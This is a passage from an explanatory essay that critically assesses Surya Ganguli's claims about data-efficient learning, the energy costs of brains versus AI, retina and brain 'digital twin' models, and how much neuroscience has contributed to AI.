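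In the same talk he called this "the first theory" to predict the slope from first principles. Several theories came earlier. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived how loss falls with model size and tested the result on GPT-type models. Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derived power-law learning from the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assumed that models learn the most frequently needed skills first, and tentatively matched this to the slope of real language models.

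None of these predicted the data slope from measurements of real text as accurately. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, put a published measurement of language into the formula of Michaud and colleagues and got a slope of 0.2, about twice the 0.095 in the best-known study. Cagnetta and colleagues make a narrower claim in their paper than the talk does, and it holds up fairly well. They say they are the first to predict the data slope from measured properties of language without adjusting anything to fit.

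It is much less clear whether the theory is right about large models. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small networks on random walks through a random graph, data with no power laws in it, and still found power-law scaling. When they replaced real text with progressively simpler imitations, the data exponent stayed near 0.5. One would expect the exponent to change if the statistics of language determined it. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their curves without subtracting a floor, which may account for part of the difference.

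In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the exponent is about one third whatever the text. They trace it to the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, which slows learning as the model's predictions become more confident. They say the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 fit early training and the steeper slope appears later. If they are right, training longer on the same text may help more than finding new text. They present this as a hypothesis, but it fits the Chinchilla results better.

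### Machine teaching

Ganguli doubts that better data selection alone will close the gap. He asks people to imagine raising a child the way developers first train an LLM, by reading random pieces of internet text aloud and then revealing the next word. He teaches his son mathematics by showing him the method, and the boy can then solve new problems without seeing millions of examples.

Ganguli wants a science of "machine teaching" to complement machine learning. In active learning, the learner chooses its own examples or runs experiments, as babies do when they play. A curriculum puts lessons in a sensible order. In social learning, people learn what others have already worked out, and over generations they keep the books most worth reading. This selection is also his best answer to the complaint that pruning needs a huge pool of data to start with, because earlier generations have already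 done the sorting for a child.

In 2024 Ganguli told Weiler, "None of that is implemented in deep learning today." This was too strong even then. Researchers had published a survey of curriculum learning in 2022, and Sorscher and colleagues had cited work on active learning with ImageNet. In the same interview, he himself called training on human feedback a form of parenting.

It is now out of date. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) applies curricula to the first stage of language-model training and cites a method that chooses data according to what the model currently needs. Developers often add a later stage of selected material, such as mathematics, and then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. Models also learn from other models, as in TinyStories. In the 2025 recipe for saving data, a small model trained to imitate a group of larger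 ones kept 83% of the benefit of combining them.

Ganguli is still right that nobody has combined these pieces into anything like a childhood. The teachers in these examples are usually models that needed enormous amounts of text themselves. The gains are also much smaller than the factor of 100,000 he is looking for. The 2025 recipe improved data efficiency by a factor of 17.5 at best, on mathematical text.

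### Can data-hungry AI plan and discover?

In 2024 Ganguli guaranteed that Weiler was better than LLMs at long-range planning, but nobody could make that guarantee now. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic describes how a model working with one researcher took 60 hours to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Results like these are fairly easy to check, so they are weaker evidence of AI's ability to carry out plans that take years to succeed or fail.

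The *Daedalus* essay claims more broadly that the ability to reach ideas as new as quantum mechanics and general relativity "remains uniquely human". Within months, AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

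The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how much of the Navier–Stokes idea came from the machine. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force.

AI has settled questions that had defeated mathematicians for generations, so if that counts as far-reaching discovery, such discovery is no longer uniquely human. Ganguli's examples involve a different kind of discovery. Einstein had to find the right question and invent the concepts to answer it, and no proof checker can confirm a new theory of nature. The autumn's proofs don't show that AI can make discoveries like Einstein's, but they make it much harder to be confident that it can't.

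They also don't show that AI has become a more efficient learner. A system can prove a great theorem after reading thousands of times more than any mathematician has. This inefficiency may not matter much in mathematics, because a model can keep inventing problems, checking its answers and learning from them. It matters more in drug discovery, where a new data point can require a laboratory experiment.

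## What can neuroscience and AI offer each other?

According to Morrison, the MIT professor who told Ganguli to ignore the brain explained, "We just need to figure out the software the brain is running." If intelligence is software, it shouldn't matter what it runs on, just as a spreadsheet gives the same totals on any laptop. Ganguli wasn't satisfied, and he now objects more specifically that the brain saves energy by not separating its software from its hardware.

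### Paying for every bit flip

A digital chip represents everything as ones and zeros and switches between them billions of times a second. Each switch pushes many electrons through transistors and has to be fast and almost never wrong. The laws of thermodynamics mean that this speed and reliability require energy, and Ganguli told Weiler that "where we went wrong was the choice of digital computation itself".

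Brains compute with much worse parts than digital chips do. Neurons work in milliseconds rather than nanoseconds, molecules drift about, and synapses (the junctions between neurons) often fail to pass a signal on. The combined result is still good and fast enough for an animal to survive. In the *Daedalus* essay, Ganguli calls this sloppiness "a feature, not a bug", since a brain uses no more energy on any step than the final answer requires. He also gives the example of addition, which a digital chip performs with a circuit of many transistors. The voltages arriving at a neuron simply add up, because that is how electric fields behave.

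Two of his biological studies support the general idea. In one, he and his colleagues calculated the smallest error a molecular sensor can achieve with a given amount of energy. The best possible sensors resembled G-protein-coupled receptors, which cells use to detect signals from outside. In the other, the researchers measured neural activity and the use of ATP, the fuel of cells, across a whole fly brain. They found evidence that the brain predicts where it will need energy and supplies it in advance. Both studies suggest that biology uses energy efficiently, but neither shows how to build a chip that uses less energy.

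Today's chips are also far from the thermodynamic limit on energy use. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A fast and reliable flip needs more than that, but chips use thousands of times more, so engineers can probably save a lot of energy without giving up digital computing.

### Is the gap really that big?

Ganguli said in the February 2026 keynote, which Digital Watch transcribed, that a brain uses 20 watts and modern AI can use 10 million watts. That is 500,000 times as much. In the essay, he says training an LLM takes tens of megawatts, or about a million times the brain's power.

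Watts measure how fast something uses energy, not how much it uses in total. The 20 watts keep a brain running for life, while the megawatts train a model once. As an illustration, suppose a person learns for 20 years and a model trains for 100 days:

20 W × 20 years ≈ 3.5 MWh

10 MW × 100 days = 24,000 MWh

The ratio is now near 7,000, which is still large but about 70 times smaller than the one in the talk. A trained model can also serve many people at once, and comparing one brain with one training run doesn't account for that. Divided among 10 million users, the training energy in this example is 2.4 kilowatt-hours each, or what a brain uses in five days. That figure excludes the energy used to produce each answer.

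The same numbers raise a doubt about Ganguli's diagnosis. He counts 100 million words for a person and 10 trillion for an LLM, so the person in the illustration uses about 0.035 watt-hours per word and the machine about 0.0024, roughly a fifteenth as much. The comparison is rough because a brain does plenty besides reading in 20 years, but it suggests that training uses so much energy largely because the model needs so much text. If so, an AI that learned from less data might save more energy than a new kind of chip.

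In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), computational neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov asks whether such comparisons amount to "comparing apples to oranges", since it isn't clear whether a brain's training includes hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Counting evolution would shrink the gap or even reverse it.

Ganguli told Weiler that generating one image takes as much energy as fully charging a phone, though he said he was going from memory. His figure is probably several times too high for an ordinary image, although a slow model on poor hardware could come close. A phone battery holds around 15 watt-hours, and a data-center chip drawing 700 watts would take more than a minute to use that much. Image generators of the time typically needed a few seconds on one such chip.

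### What could AI copy?

Ganguli wants engineers to rethink computing "from electrons to algorithms", using slow, noisy analog devices that are reliable only in combination. He also works on quantum hardware in which atoms act as neurons and photons act as synapses. This hardware can run Hopfield's memory network, and he reports that it stores memories more robustly than the original. He gives no figures for energy savings.

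His other suggestion concerns the brain's layout. Vertebrate brains have kept the same main parts for 500 million years, including the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. In Ganguli's account, each part learns in its own way. Some find patterns without labeled examples, some correct their errors against a right answer, and some learn from reward. The parts exchange only limited information. A transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, instead repeats one kind of layer many times, and developers train it as a whole. They use several kinds of training in sequence, but apply them all to the same network.

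Ganguli suspects that specialized parts would let AI learn from less data. He may well be right, but he names no AI system built this way that beats a transformer. He also told Weiler that "we don't understand the theoretical principles" by which brain regions work together, which makes them hard to copy.

More modest borrowing has had some success. In preliminary work described by Quanta Magazine, Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. Ramaswamy warns that biological detail takes computing power, so engineers have to find out which details are worth including. Many features of the brain exist because it is made of cells and has to grow, and nobody knows in advance which of them matter for intelligence.

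### A working model of the retina

Ganguli has had much more success using AI to advance neuroscience than the reverse. His best example is a model of the retina, the layered sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that processes images before they reach the brain. He published it in 2023 with Steve Baccus, Niru Maheswaranathan (a co-author of the first diffusion paper) and others, and explained it to Weiler in some detail.

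The researchers began with a neural network whose layers roughly matched those of a retina, and trained it to predict how a real retina responds to movies of natural scenes. It did so better than any earlier model. They then tested it on stimuli it had not trained on, the artificial ones, such as flashes and moving bars, that physiologists had used to test retinas for two decades. Some of these have odd effects. If a light flashes in a steady rhythm and one flash is missing, the retina responds at the moment the flash was due. If a moving bar suddenly reverses, the retina sends a burst of activity that it doesn't send when the bar keeps going. The model gave the right result for all eight classes of stimuli.

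To find out how, the researchers searched the network for the parts that mattered most to the response for each class and set the others aside, which left a small sub-circuit. According to Ganguli, each sub-circuit matched the explanation that experimenters had already pieced together. The analysis also produced a new prediction about the kind of circuit behind the response to a missing flash.

Nobody had tested that prediction when Ganguli spoke to Weiler in May 2024. In the 2026 essay he still describes the model's predictions as testable and reports no test. A test would matter because the rest of the study shows only that the method can recover known answers. In the keynote, Ganguli said the model had reproduced two decades of experiments "in a matter of days". But the modelers could take the idea of leaving out a flash from the physiologists, who had to think of it themselves. He was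 franker with Weiler, admitting that his team would never have known the model was right without those experiments.

Ganguli hopes that AI will eventually fit a model to an animal's brain activity, extract a hypothesis, design an experiment to test it, and repeat the cycle with the results. The retina study covers the first half of that cycle.

### Swapping one mystery for another

Weiler brought up a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers draw a map as large as the kingdom, which is perfectly accurate but useless. A model of the brain as complicated as the brain itself might be useless too. Ganguli shared this worry, which he said "sort of keeps me up at night". A model can predict nearly all the variation in a set of recordings without helping anyone understand what the circuit is doing.

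His answer is *model reduction*, the step in the retina study that cut the network down to small sub-circuits. Other groups have tried something similar. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, started with a large network that predicted the activity of neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain. The large network had millions of adjustable numbers, which made it hard to see what it was computing, so they looked for a much smaller one that could still predict the neurons' activity.

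Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, is warier of the whole approach. His *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026) compares what AI offers neuroscience with epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used for a thousand years to predict the planets' positions. Epicycles gave useful predictions even though the picture behind them was wrong. Neuroscientists remain split on this. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (Mesa, 2026) reports on a published exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

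Model reduction is a good answer for the retina, where decades of experiments could confirm that the small circuits were the real ones. It is a weaker answer for deeper parts of the brain, because a sub-circuit explains how the model gets its result, and the brain may get the same result in another way. One check is to compare the model with anatomy. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes a model of the mouse visual cortex from Andreas Tolias's group at Stanford. The researchers compared its predictions about cell types and connections with electron-microscope images of the tissue.

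### Writing to a brain

Researchers can also test a model by using it to change what a brain does. In the essay, Ganguli cites a study of V4 that used a digital twin to find images that would make particular neurons fire strongly. The images also made the real neurons fire strongly.

An earlier experiment in mice, which James Marshel and others published in 2019, went further by replacing the image with direct stimulation of neurons. The researchers taught mice to respond in different ways to striped patterns at different angles, and recorded which neurons in the visual cortex fired for each. Then they removed the patterns and used light to stimulate neurons that normally fired for one of them. Stimulating twenty well-chosen neurons was enough to make the mice respond as if they had seen that pattern.

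Ganguli told the audience in India that his team could "make the mouse hallucinate". He told Weiler, more carefully, that they had at least made it behave as if it saw something. The experiment supports only the second claim, because a mouse can't report what it saw and can only choose the response it learned. The AI was also fairly simple. In his essay, Ganguli calls the programs that read the mouse's neural activity "simple decoders", and much of the credit belongs to the optical technology from Karl Deisseroth's Stanford laboratory. By 2024 that laboratory could record about 10,000 neurons and stimulate about 1,000.

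The epilepsy study is closer to medicine. Ganguli and two colleagues built a model that reproduced seizures across the brain, and used explainable AI to work out how the seizures started. They calculated signals that would change the strength of the model's seizures, then used the same signals to control seizures in a real brain. Neither the essay nor the keynote gives the size of the effect or mentions human patients, so it is too early to call this a treatment. But controlling real seizures is better evidence for the model than a good fit to recordings, since a model that had the causes wrong would be unlikely to produce signals that work.

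Ganguli and Deisseroth have also found what Morrison describes as a previously unrecognized type of cell. In rodents, they stimulated neurons that carry expectations and memories into the cortex while recording tens of thousands of neurons nearby. The same small group of cells responded whichever neurons they stimulated, and this group seems to damp activity before it runs out of control. Deisseroth found that these cells were missing in patients with schizophrenia. If confirmed, this could help explain hallucinations. The team analyzed the recordings with mathematical tools that researchers also use on large artificial networks.

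### What does AI owe to neuroscience?

In 2022 Ganguli and more than two dozen other researchers called for investment in NeuroAI. Their paper, *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), states that neuroscience "has long been an important driver of progress" in AI. This is hard to dispute for the early decades. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts were trying to describe the nervous system in 1943 when they came up with the first artificial neural network. Convolutional networks follow a simplified version of what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats, where successive layers of neurons respond to increasingly complex shapes.

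Neuroscience contributed much less to the methods behind today's models. Quanta Magazine notes that backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight in a deep network should change, "wasn't directly based in neuroscience", and that most computer scientists aren't thinking primarily about the brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* explains that the transformer moved even further from the brain. Ten years ago, networks with internal loops, like those in the brain, looked like the best way to handle language. The transformer dropped the loops in 2017. It doesn't track time internally, and records word order by attaching a position to each word. Its "attention" scores how strongly each word relates to every other, using a multiplication that would be awkward to carry out with neurons, and has little to do with attention in people.

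In the *Daedalus* essay, Ganguli links the transformer to the older tradition by noting that it is closely related to a modified Hopfield network. The paper he cites for this came out in 2020, three years after the transformer. The mathematics is interesting, but a similarity noticed afterward doesn't show that the brain inspired the design.

Zador told Middlebrooks (2024) that the transformer is "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI". He still thinks AI has important things to learn from biology, and he considers alignment in some sense the most fundamental of them. He also suspects that animals owe their flexibility to something like a curriculum during development. His case rests on problems that AI hasn't solved, so the transformer's success doesn't count against it. David Sussillo, another signer of the 2022 paper, has worked at Google Brain, Meta and Stanford. In *Neuroscience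 gave AI its start. What happens now?*, Sussillo (2026) discusses how the fields grew apart and where they might meet again. According to the interview's caption, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still help AI in the long term.

The citation evidence is slightly more encouraging. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) finds that the connection is real and growing. According to a commentary in the same magazine, citation graphs may underestimate the influence of neuroscience because they miss the people who brought ideas from one field to the other. Ganguli is one of those people, although the idea he is best known for bringing to AI came from thermodynamics.

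So far, Ganguli has offered more reasons to expect neuroscience to improve modern AI than examples of it doing so. His retina, mouse and epilepsy examples all show AI or its mathematics helping neuroscience, and none of them made an AI system better. His clearest example of brain research contributing to AI is Hopfield's network, which dates from 1982. The work on sensors and fly brains may help AI hardware one day.

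### Teaching AI with brain recordings

Ganguli has an experiment in mind that could supply such a case. He described to Weiler a "biohybrid" network that learns to solve a problem while also learning to imitate the neural activity of an animal solving the same problem. Brains are much harder to fool than AI, and he wonders whether some of that robustness would carry over to the network. In 2024 he called the idea both "kind of crazy" and "eminently doable".

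It is now part of a much larger program. Tolias leads the Enigma Project, which trains models with about a billion weights on what an animal sees, how its neurons respond and what it does, according to Stanford University's *The Enigma Project*. Ganguli's startup, Metamorphic, plans to help extend such models to the whole primate brain. Its founders include people who worked on Enigma and on Neuropixels, probes that record many neurons at once, according to the company's job advertisements. The advertisements describe aims, not results. In one, Metamorphic predicts that the next advances will come from "a change in form, beyond scale".

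Enigma's models are still transformers, the design that Ganguli criticizes for learning inefficiently, and the plan is to give them a great deal of data. Other groups are taking the same approach. Mesa reports that Meta, Neuralink and others have also released or started building large brain models this year, backed by tens of millions of dollars. In November Stanford launched a Digital Brain Project that will scan human volunteers, though Chan (2026) reports in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that it was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit them.

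These models may be very useful to neuroscientists whether or not they help AI. To show a benefit for AI, researchers would have to train two copies of a network on the same task, one with brain recordings and one without, and find that the first learns from fewer examples or is harder to fool.
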